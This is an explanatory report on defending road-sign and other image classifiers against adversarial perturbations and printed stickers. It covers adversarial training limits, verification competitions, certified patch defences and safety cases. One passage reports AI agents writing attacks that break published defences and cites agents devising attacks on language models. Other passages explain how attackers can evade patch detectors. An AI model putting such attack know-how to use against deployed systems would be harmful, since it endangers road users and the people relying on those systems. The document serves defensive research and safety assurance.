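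Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one way past the defence. A passed test shows that the attacks tried did not work within the stated budget. This is useful evidence, especially if skilled people tried hard to break the defence, but it does not guarantee that other attacks will fail.

### The cost of closing the gap

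About a quarter of CIFAR-10 images still fool the best network on the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether more computing power would fix this. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of computer-generated images, and fitted the results to a formula. With perfect training images it is

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but *E* remains however large they become.

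They used the formula to balance network size and training data more efficiently, and set the 73.71 percent record that Amini and colleagues later improved. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. One of their largest training runs took just over 10²¹ calculations, close to a billion times fewer.

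This is a very long extrapolation, and it applies to one family of networks and one style of training. A better algorithm could change it completely. But it suggests that a company can't expect to solve the problem by training the same kind of network for longer.

The 90 percent ceiling seems to come partly from the test itself. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would have been about 90 percent. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the object named by the label. In 39 percent of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like a different object.

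Those 727 images are therefore not adversarial examples in the strict sense, and leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. The study was small, and the people judging the images had built the network whose score improved. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a perturbation budget of 8 may obscure them more easily than it would a sharp photograph of a road sign. Even after the correction, the network fails on about one image in five, and a person would probably classify those images correctly.

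### AI agents that attack defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can find the weakness in a new defence, a task that used to take an expert. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write an attack within a fixed budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark contains 51 real defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

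The agents worked in four stages: getting the defence running in a suitable form, obtaining a usable gradient, making FGSM work, and extending it to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in March 2025, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, a success rate of about 21 percent.

Scores had already risen by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37 percent. They broke 79 and 87 percent of the simplified defences, respectively.

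An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. They also failed to find a way around obfuscated gradients, which human experts had learned to do by 2018. A successful attack is more informative, but it does not always prove that the original defence was weak. The benchmark's designers warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings.

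These scores are the latest available, but they probably understate what agents can do now. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe Claude Mythos Preview as far better than earlier models at the related skill of turning software flaws into working attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining ideas from them.

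In the March tests, an attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, a manufacturer could probably afford to run many attempts before releasing a product, and so could an attacker who obtained a copy of the model.

### Looking for patches

Nearly all of these figures concern small changes spread across an image. One defence against stickers is a separate program that searches the image for a patch and removes it before classification. A detector that Bunzel and two colleagues published in 2023 looks for regions of high entropy, where the pixel values are unusually varied and hard to predict, as they are in many early patches.

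An attacker who knows about the detector can add a penalty for high entropy when computing the patch, much as Thys and colleagues penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. This kind of detector might also miss Ma and colleagues' generated posters, which look like ordinary pictures. Detectors of other adversarial examples have a poor record against attackers who take them into account. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2017 study that bypassed ten such detectors.

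False alarms are a problem too, since leaves, graffiti and crowded shop windows also contain a lot of irregular detail. Even a correct detection may not be enough, because if the software blanks out the part of a stop sign covered by a sticker, the classifier has to recognise the sign from what is left.

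## Robustness shown by proof

An attack test can only show that the attacks someone tried did not work. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can work on a particular image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If *f* is the classifier, *x* the image and *S*(*x*) the set of all images an attacker could turn it into, a certificate establishes that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*)

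The set might contain every image within a perturbation budget, or every image that differs from *x* only inside one small square. Such a set is too large to check one image at a time. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a photograph with 150,528 values has up to 17¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions, a number with about 185,000 digits.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof of robustness exists. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes it as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound, so a network's true accuracy under attack lies between the two.

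### Calculating the worst case

For the three-pixel stop sign classifier, the proof is short. The score is 0.8 and the weights are 4, −2 and 1. Their absolute values sum to 7, so a budget of ε can lower the score by at most 7ε. With a budget of 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.1, and the answer must stay "stop sign". With a budget of 0.12, it can fall to −0.04, the score FGSM produced.

A program called a verifier calculates the range of values each unit in a deep network can take, one layer at a time. Suppose a pixel *x* can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Unit A outputs *x*, while unit B outputs *x* − 0.5 if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network subtracts B from A and outputs "stop sign" if the result is above 0.35. A is at least 0.4 and B is at most 0.1, so the result is at least 0.3, which is too low to prove that the output is always "stop sign".

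That bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest A with the highest B, which can't occur at the same pixel value. The verifier can fix this by splitting the range of *x* at 0.5. If *x* is at most 0.5, B is zero and the result is at least 0.4. If *x* is at least 0.5, A is at least 0.5 and B is at most 0.1, so the result is at least 0.4. Both bounds are above 0.35, so the proof is complete.

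This method, called branch and bound, can settle any such question about a network of this kind if it has enough time. But each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion. The best verifiers therefore reduce splitting by computing tighter bounds. They express each unit's limits as straight-line functions of the inputs, which accounts for some of the units' shared dependence on those inputs, and they split only where the bounds are still too loose.

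### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how well 13 verifiers did in July 2026. Each question consisted of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The main track had 24 groups of questions, up from 16 in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

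The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But almost a third of the questions were about a small sentence classifier, so the results on images are more informative about vision systems.

| Network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
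| ResNet, small ImageNet photographs | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Very small YOLO detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The organisers of several groups had removed the easy images, so these figures are not certified accuracies. The VGG-16 result shows that a network with 138 million parameters can no longer be assumed to be too large for a proof, although in some of those questions the attacker could change only a single pixel.

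The traffic sign classifiers did worst. Two of the three classified more than 95 percent of German road signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36 of the 45 questions, with budgets from 1 to 15. The next best verifier found them for 22 questions and the third for one. These networks force many internal values to be either 1 or −1, so their gradients are of little use, as with the rounding defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. An attack test that missed these adversarial examples would have counted the images as correctly classified, whereas a verifier that missed them would have had to report the questions as unsettled.

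Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer in the main track. α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, and its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, compared with the winner's 123. This might be a real advance, but that group of questions excluded most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the networks they check round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

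Developers can make proofs easier by training a network on its calculated bounds as well as on images. Ladner and colleagues tested six networks trained this way, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image for the proof. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2, one network classified 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6 percent, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0 and 72.6 percent. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3 percent, but it might be more robust than the first because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images.

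The best certified accuracy among these networks at the usual budget of 8 was 35.5 percent, and that network classified only 57.2 percent of unaltered images correctly. The leader on RobustBench is far more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images, but its accuracy under attack is not proven.

Proofs can cover much more when a network has few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that produce turning advice for aircraft to avoid a collision, based on five numbers describing the situation. The properties to be proved cover whole ranges of situations instead of only the images close to one test image. Some of the original proofs took days, but α,β-CROWN now settles all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes each. It proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

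### Randomized smoothing

Calculating bounds requires going through the network layer by layer. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and adding random noise to its input. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change as long as the overall length of the attacker's change is less than

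*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is again the point on a bell curve with a share *p* to its left. (A slightly more general version also uses the probability of the second most common label.)

The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how many labels can change. In the worst case, all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction the attacker moves. Moving a distance *r* towards that boundary then reduces the probability of the original label from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). The smoothed classifier keeps its label as long as this probability is above one half, and the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the boundary. Ford and colleagues' formula for the nearest error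 has the same form, but they used it to predict errors in ordinary networks, whose boundaries are not really flat.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99 percent of noisy copies get the label "stop sign". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, at least 91 percent of noisy copies still get that label. At a distance of 1.0 the guaranteed share is 63 percent, and at 1.16 it is 50 percent.

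A radius of 1.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, limits the combined length of all the changes to an image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph, it allows each value to change by 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003, which is about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. Changing every value by one full level, roughly the change that made the classifier label a panda a gibbon, has a length of 1.52 and falls outside the guarantee. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a length of 1.73 and also falls outside it, so the certificate is almost useless against stickers.

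More noise increases σ but makes the images harder to classify, which tends to lower *p* and the accuracy. The developer also has to estimate *p* from a sample. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the developer can be 99.9 percent confident only that *p* is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.60. Certifying each frame this way for a camera that records 30 frames per second would take 300,000 runs of the network every second.

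### Hiding the patch

Patches need a different kind of proof because they can change a small region by any amount. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a way to remove the patch without knowing where it is. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defence and can put anything into one square anywhere in the image, but that the defender knows an upper limit on the square's size.

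The defender prepares a set of masks, which are blank squares in fixed positions. The masks have to be large and numerous enough that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a patch 32 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, six rows of six overlapping masks are enough if each mask is 64 pixels wide. The procedure, called double-masking, then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask to the image separately and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
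2. If they disagree, take each mask that produced a minority label and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all the results still have that minority label, return it. Otherwise, discard it.
3. If no minority label survives, return the majority label.

Suppose a stop sign carries an adversarial sticker. Of the 36 results with one mask, 30 are "speed limit 80", 4 are "stop" and 2 are "give way". The procedure tests "give way" by adding second masks. When one of them covers the sticker, the label changes to "stop", so the procedure discards "give way". It then tests "stop", starting from a mask that covers the sticker. The label stays "stop" whichever second mask is added, so the procedure returns "stop", even though only 4 of the 36 results with one mask were correct.

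This is guaranteed to work if the classifier gives the correct label to the clean image under every possible pair of masks, including the same mask twice. For 36 masks, that means checking 666 masked images. Now let the attacker add any patch. Some mask, *M*, covers it completely, and once *M* is in place the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask. There are then three possibilities:

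- All the labels in step 1 agree. The result for *M* is correct, so they are all correct.
- The correct label is in the minority. Adding any second mask to *M* gives a masked version of the clean image, which the classifier labels correctly, so the correct label passes step 2. A wrong minority label cannot pass, because *M* is also one of its second masks and changes the label to the correct one.
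- The correct label is in the majority. Every wrong minority label fails for the same reason, and step 3 returns the correct one.

This argument holds whatever the patch looks like and however the attacker computed it. It also holds for any kind of classifier network, so the defence can use the most accurate one available.

On ImageNet in 2021, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 percent of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1 percent against a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. Earlier certified defences had classified only about 55 percent of unaltered images correctly. The 21.8 percent of images that PatchCleanser classified correctly but could not certify were those for which some pair of masks led to a wrong label, perhaps by hiding too much of the object.

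### A guaranteed warning

A defence can cover more images if it only has to detect an attack, without recovering the correct label. The simplest version applies one mask at a time and warns if any masked image gets a different label from the one predicted for the unmasked image. If every masked version of a clean image gets the correct label, no patch can cause an error without a warning, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label.

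This fails for an image such as a 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads as 100 km/h when certain masks cover part of it. An attacker can put the patch under one of those masks and make every result read 100. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, December 2025) presents HiCert, a method that can certify many such images. It also warns if any masked result has a confidence below a threshold. Suppose that, on the clean sign, every wrong masked result has a confidence below 0.8. The attacker cannot raise the confidence of the result whose mask covers the patch, so that result either disagrees with the attacker's label or agrees with low confidence, and HiCert warns in both cases.

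The table compares HiCert, using a threshold of 0.8, with the simple version, and all figures are percentages. The patches covered 2 percent of the image, or 2.4 percent for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy, simple version | Certified accuracy, HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.5 | 69.3 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.2 | 75.0 | 88.4 |
| German traffic signs | 97.5 | 74.3 | 91.7 |

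HiCert can certify nearly every image that the classifier labels correctly, but it gives many more false alarms than the simple version. On ImageNet, it gave a warning on 48.6 percent of the unaltered images that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 16.0 percent for the simple version. Certified accuracy does not account for these false alarms, so a detector that always gave a warning would score perfectly despite being useless. A fairer measure is the share of all images that are correctly labelled, certified and free of warnings. On ImageNet, this was 69.3 percent with the simple version and 42.4 percent with HiCert.

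HiCert's extra warnings make the remaining answers more reliable. When it gave no warning on unaltered ImageNet images, the classifier was right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent for the simple version. The additional images HiCert certifies also needed protection. Zhou and colleagues attacked the simple version with 32-pixel patches and defeated it on almost all the ImageNet images it could not certify, and on more than a quarter of such traffic-sign images.

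### Certifying images after deployment

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to test images whose correct labels are known. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee predictions on individual images in deployment. There, the correct label is unknown and the image may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser may still recover the right label, but the system has no way to check whether the guarantee applies.

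*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem. If the received image contains one patch, the clean image differs from it only inside that patch, so placing another patch over the same area could reproduce the clean image. If a proof shows that no patch placed on the received image can change the model's answer, the answer must be the same as for the clean image.

The proof considers adding a patch to an image that may already have one, so it has to allow for two patches. MRCert therefore uses more masks. If every pair of masks leaves the received image's label unchanged, MRCert returns that label, and certifies it if every set of three masks also leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask after which adding any two more leaves the label unchanged. It returns the label predicted with that mask, and certifies it if, for some such mask, adding any three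 more also leaves the label unchanged. If both checks fail, it can still return its best guess, but without a certificate.

To test this, the researchers ran a patch attack on 500 random images from each dataset. The last column gives the percentage of successfully attacked images for which MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate. All images were 224 pixels wide. ImageNette is an easier set of photographs with ten classes.

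| Dataset | Patch width in pixels | Clean images certified | Attacked images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 57.8 | 35.1 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 39.5 | 24.8 |
| ImageNette | 16 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| ImageNette | 32 | 89.6 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 86.2 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 67.4 | 46.6 |

PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of the attacked images, and the researchers prove that no method of its type could. But it certified 63.5 percent of clean ImageNet images for the smaller patch and 53.4 percent for the larger one, more than MRCert did.

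Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took MRCert 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A car at 30 mph travels about 33 metres in that time. The certificate also guarantees only that the label matches the one for the clean image, so if the classifier misreads the clean sign, MRCert can certify the wrong label.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for a 32-pixel patch does not cover a 33-pixel patch. This matters on a road because a sticker 32 pixels wide in the camera image at 20 metres is 64 pixels wide at 10 metres. The defender can prepare for larger patches, but *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that this requires larger masks, which hide more of the scene, and that using more masks takes more computation. Multiple patches are even harder to defend against. Zhou and colleagues report that two leading methods could not certify any 224-pixel image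 against two patches 48 pixels wide. HiCert lost at most about 2 points of certified accuracy when tested with two patches or with rectangular patches, but it gave more false alarms.

Most certificates do not cover changes in lighting. Brightening a whole image by 5 percent of the brightness range changes every value by almost 13 grey levels, more than a budget of 8 allows, and no mask can cover the change. A verifier can prove robustness to other kinds of change if someone can describe them mathematically. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 questions about camera movement, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

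Detectors have much weaker guarantees than classifiers. The YOLO detector in the competition was a simplified version that takes images only 52 pixels wide. The property required at least one box to keep identifying the original object, which rules out a hiding attack but not an appearing attack. *PatchDEMUX* extends double-masking to classifiers that give several labels to one image, but these labels do not locate the objects. Masking also has a problem with distant objects, since a mask 64 pixels wide would completely hide a sign 40 pixels wide. The developer could crop the image around the sign first, but the crop would depend on a detector that has no certificate. Zhou and colleagues leave video to future work.

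Certified accuracy on a test set is a statistical estimate of certified accuracy on new images. If 62 percent of test images have certificates, about 62 percent of similar new images should have them too, but the rate may differ for images from another country or season.

### Why a narrow proof is still worth having

Certificates have so many exclusions that they may not be worth the trouble. A proof that covers changes of less than one grey level does not protect against a sticker, and attackers can choose a kind of change that the proof leaves out.

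But an attack test has all the same exclusions as a proof. A test with a budget of 8 provides no evidence about fog, larger stickers or video, and even within its budget it can miss an attack that works. A correct proof rules out every attack within its budget, so it does not get weaker as attackers gain better methods or more capable AI agents. For the same network, image and set of changes, a certificate is therefore always stronger evidence than a passed test.

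Developers often have to choose between a network with a firmer guarantee and one that is more accurate on ordinary images. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 35.5 percent certified accuracy gives a firmer guarantee than the RobustBench leader, but it misclassifies more than 40 percent of ordinary images, so almost nobody should prefer it in a product. Patch certificates reduce accuracy much less. PatchCURE and MRCert both classify more than 81 percent of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and their guarantees cover a change that someone could make with a printer.

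## What a safety case can conclude from this evidence

A company selling a car that reads road signs will usually have good test results, perhaps a certificate of robustness against small patches, and no proof that covers every attack. Its safety case has to establish what this evidence implies for the safety of the whole car. Ordinary test statistics are useful for assessing accidental errors, but they provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

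### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 3,000 independent tests and never misses one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *N* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the number of tests needed to show, with confidence *c*, that the failure rate is below *p*:

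*N* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector's failure rate is below 0.1 percent requires 2,995 tests without a failure. A detector that missed one sign in 1,000 would have a 5 percent chance of passing that many tests in a row.

Camera frames are a poor unit for this count because detections in frames of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together. At 35 mph, a 30-frame-per-second camera records about 150 frames of a sign over the last 80 metres, so 3,000 frames may show only 20 signs. If the detector misses none of the 20, that shows only that it misses fewer than about 14 percent of signs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the assumption of independence between successive decisions as "only approximate, at best".

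The result also applies only to signs that are encountered in the same way as the test signs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that nobody knows exactly how often the conditions that trigger errors will occur, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. A carmaker can improve the approximation for fog or dirt by collecting more data, but an attacker picks an input because the detector fails on it.

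If 500 cars with this detector pass a junction every day and the miss rate is 0.1 percent, one car misses the sign every two days on average. If someone then attaches a sticker that hides the sign from the detector on 90 percent of approaches, 450 cars a day miss the sign. The 3,000 tests were sound, but none of the test signs carried that sticker.

The carmaker could try to include attacks in the average. If a share *q* of signs carry a sticker that works with probability *a*, the overall miss rate is (1 − *q*)*p* + *qa*. One attacked sign in 1,000 would then nearly double the rate, from 0.1 to 0.19 percent. But a survey of today's roads cannot establish *q*, because it depends on what people decide to do and could rise quickly once someone publishes a working pattern. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) proposes combining evidence of robustness with information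 on how the software will be used. This makes sense for accidents, but weighting inputs by how often they normally occur would mean that an attacker's pattern barely affected the result.

Even without attackers, testing alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe enough. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images it would take to show directly that a car's perception causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. The most favourable estimate is 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label. A safety case therefore has to rely partly on how the system is built.

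### Does the weakness make a system unacceptable?

The case against using such a perception system has five premises:

1. Inputs that cause failures exist close to ordinary ones.
2. Someone can bring these inputs about in the scene or the image file.
3. The rest of the system passes the error on.
4. Harm follows.
5. Nobody can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

If all five hold, the system fails the usual standard for a safety case, because the manufacturer has to show that the risk is acceptable.

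The best supported of these premises is that nearby failures exist. Researchers have found them in nearly every kind of image network they have attacked with full access, so a manufacturer should assume its network has them too, except where a certificate rules them out.

Causing such a failure in a real scene is harder. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tried to repeat a published attack on a traffic-sign classifier. Their version worked in 75 percent of simulated views, close to the published 78 percent, but in only 55 percent of a different simulated set. In a further test, the success rate fell from 70 to 23 percent when they changed the perspective, and to 7 percent when they also increased the image's brightness and saturation and gave the patch a slightly wrong angle and colour. When they attached patches printed on office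 paper to a real stop sign in a laboratory, a small change in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked.

Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that an attack on a real road would take considerable resources and knowledge. They had expertise but limited time, and studied only one attack in detail. Their results suggest that a casual vandal would struggle. A skilled team can sometimes succeed, however, because Ma and colleagues' posters later fooled two production cars.

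Whether an error spreads from one component to the next depends on how long it lasts and what other information the system has. *The missing link* (2021) describes a safety case that connects errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors. For example, if a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, the planner may receive the wrong speed for it and plan a left turn into the car's path. *FRAME* (2025) criticises common attack-testing tools for leaving out these links between components, along with operating constraints and the feasibility of the attack.

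The harm also depends on which wrong answer the model gives. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) scores each kind of mistake by multiplying its probability by its severity. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though reading a 20 speed limit sign as 70 could cause a crash, while mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing still warns the driver.

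The last premise is the most disputed. Hamon and Junklewitz treat risk as likelihood times impact, and find the likelihood hard to estimate because there is little evidence about attackers' motives and costs. But requiring this estimate in every safety case would rule out ordinary cars too, because nobody can calculate the probability that someone will drop a brick from a motorway bridge.

A better standard is to compare the new system with what it replaces. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* includes this comparison as one way to set an acceptable risk. Removing a stop sign also endangers human drivers, so it adds little to the risk of switching to automated cars. A sticker that only cameras misread does add to that risk, and it may fool every car with the same software, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same junction.

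The table applies the argument to four products.

| Premise | Driver-assistance sign reader | Autonomous vehicle | Diagnostic aid | Landing aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby failures exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Someone can cause them | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if they handle the files | Doubtful for outsiders |
| The system passes the error on | Often, as a wrong symbol or speed | Depends on maps and other sensors | Depends on whether a doctor also reads the image | Unlikely if instruments and pilots check it |
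| Harm follows | Rarely, if the driver is attentive | Possible, with no driver to step in | Possible, through wrong or missed treatment | Possibly catastrophic |
| The risk cannot be shown to be acceptable | No for a display, unclear if it sets the speed | Yes, unless the car can cope without the detector | No, if the files are secure and a doctor checks | No for an aid, unclear if it lands the aircraft alone |

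The argument is therefore strongest against an autonomous vehicle that relies on one camera model and weakest against a sign reader that only shows the driver a symbol, because the driver can look at the road.

A diagnostic aid could lose its main protection against wrong answers without any change to the software. This would happen if a hospital stopped having a doctor read each scan because the software had done well. AMLAS therefore treats the amount of independent checking by clinicians as part of the description of a cancer-screening system.

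Because a crash would be so severe, even a doubtful route of attack on a landing aid deserves attention. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an aerospace industry report with recommendations on both model robustness and runtime checks.

### A small safety case for a stop-sign detector

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a stop-sign detector. Three of their requirements describe what the car needs:

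- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1 percent in each frame.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

They translate these into a requirement that the model reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction, with up to half of the sign covered. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the bounding boxes.

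These requirements are reasonable for accidental failures, but an attacker could exploit the gaps between them. At 35 mph, 5 percent of the frames within 80 metres is about seven frames. If the detector misses seven in a row, Apollo's tracker would already have dropped the sign, although later detections could restore it. If false detections occur independently in 1 percent of frames, any given six consecutive frames have a one-in-a-trillion chance of all containing one, but an effective adversarial poster could produce six in a row on every approach.

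The ranges also include no deliberately designed patterns. A detector might recognise a sign half-hidden by leaves but miss one with a small sticker computed to fool it. AMLAS allows a requirement covering such patterns, because it includes security wherever security affects the safety of the model's output, but the manufacturer has to add that requirement.

Suppose an operator wants to run driverless shuttles at up to 30 mph on fixed routes with 400 stop signs. The table sets out a small safety case for this service. The top claim is that the shuttles stop safely wherever a stop sign requires them to.

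| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds ordinary signs | 3,000 different signs, with no misses | Covers only signs like those in the test |
| It finds them in bad conditions | Tests across the ranges of weather, light, damage and obstruction | Says little about designed patterns |
| Stickers up to a stated size do not hide a sign | Attacks by an outside team, with printed stickers and full access to the model | A better attack or a larger sticker may work |
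| The shuttle stops even if the detector misses the sign | A test at all 400 signs with the detector's output deleted | Signs added since the last map update |
| A false stop sign does not cause dangerous braking | Tests with false detections inserted at many points on the routes | A following driver may still react badly |
| The operator finds and removes attacks | Drills, and logs of disagreements between camera and map | The first shuttles to pass get no benefit |

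The test with the deleted output matters most for attacks. It assumes the attacker has already succeeded against the detector, so the operator does not need to know how likely that is or which method the attacker used. The shuttle slows down because its map contains a stop sign, so it does not rely on the camera.

A random sample would not be enough for this test. A sample of about 300 signs with no failures would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the map fails at fewer than 1 percent of signs, but an attacker could look for a sign missing from the map and put the sticker there. Although nobody can check every possible image, the operator can avoid this problem by checking all 400 signs, because the routes are fixed.

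The evidence must also come from the version of the model that the shuttle will use. Paterson and colleagues describe moving a detector to a smaller computer, which stores the network's weights less precisely, and rerunning the verification there. Attack tests also need to be rerun there, since a small change to the weights could change which patterns fool the detector.

With this evidence, the operator can claim that the shuttle stops at mapped signs even when someone has fooled the detector, but not that the detector resists all stickers. If the shuttle had no map, the safety case would depend on the sticker tests, and a single better attack could undermine it.

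Published examples show that safety cases are feasible for real software. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, using AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence. Paterson and colleagues describe one for a wildfire alert system, built around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. In another application, to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, doctors and engineers had to revisit the original hazard analysis after deployment. They had found a new hazard in which the software correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

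*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) links a safety case for an automated parking system to confidence values calculated while the system operates. These values could show when operating conditions no longer match the safety case's evidence. They may be less useful during an attack, because a fooled network often assigns high confidence to its wrong output.

### Protecting the model or the system around it

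The shuttle case follows what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers using this approach trust the machine-learning model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts they can check thoroughly, rather than trying to build confidence in the model itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attention is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and they recommend the opposite. Their reason, given in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), is that nobody can assure the accuracy of perception based on machine learning.

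A patch certificate does establish something about a model, so it may support narrow claims in a safety case. For a stop-sign detector with no certificate, the safety case has to rely mostly on the surrounding system.

A more robust model is still worth having if it is nearly as accurate on ordinary images as a less robust one. It makes attacks harder and leaves fewer errors for other parts of the system to catch.

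A runtime monitor checks the system's decisions while it operates. In one common design, the main software proposes an action, a separate checker allows or rejects it, and a simple fallback takes over after a rejection. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends deriving such checks from the safety goal. To prevent collisions, for example, a monitor can compare the car's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to any obstacle. This works whether a sticker or fog caused the camera to fail, as long as the laser detects the obstacle.

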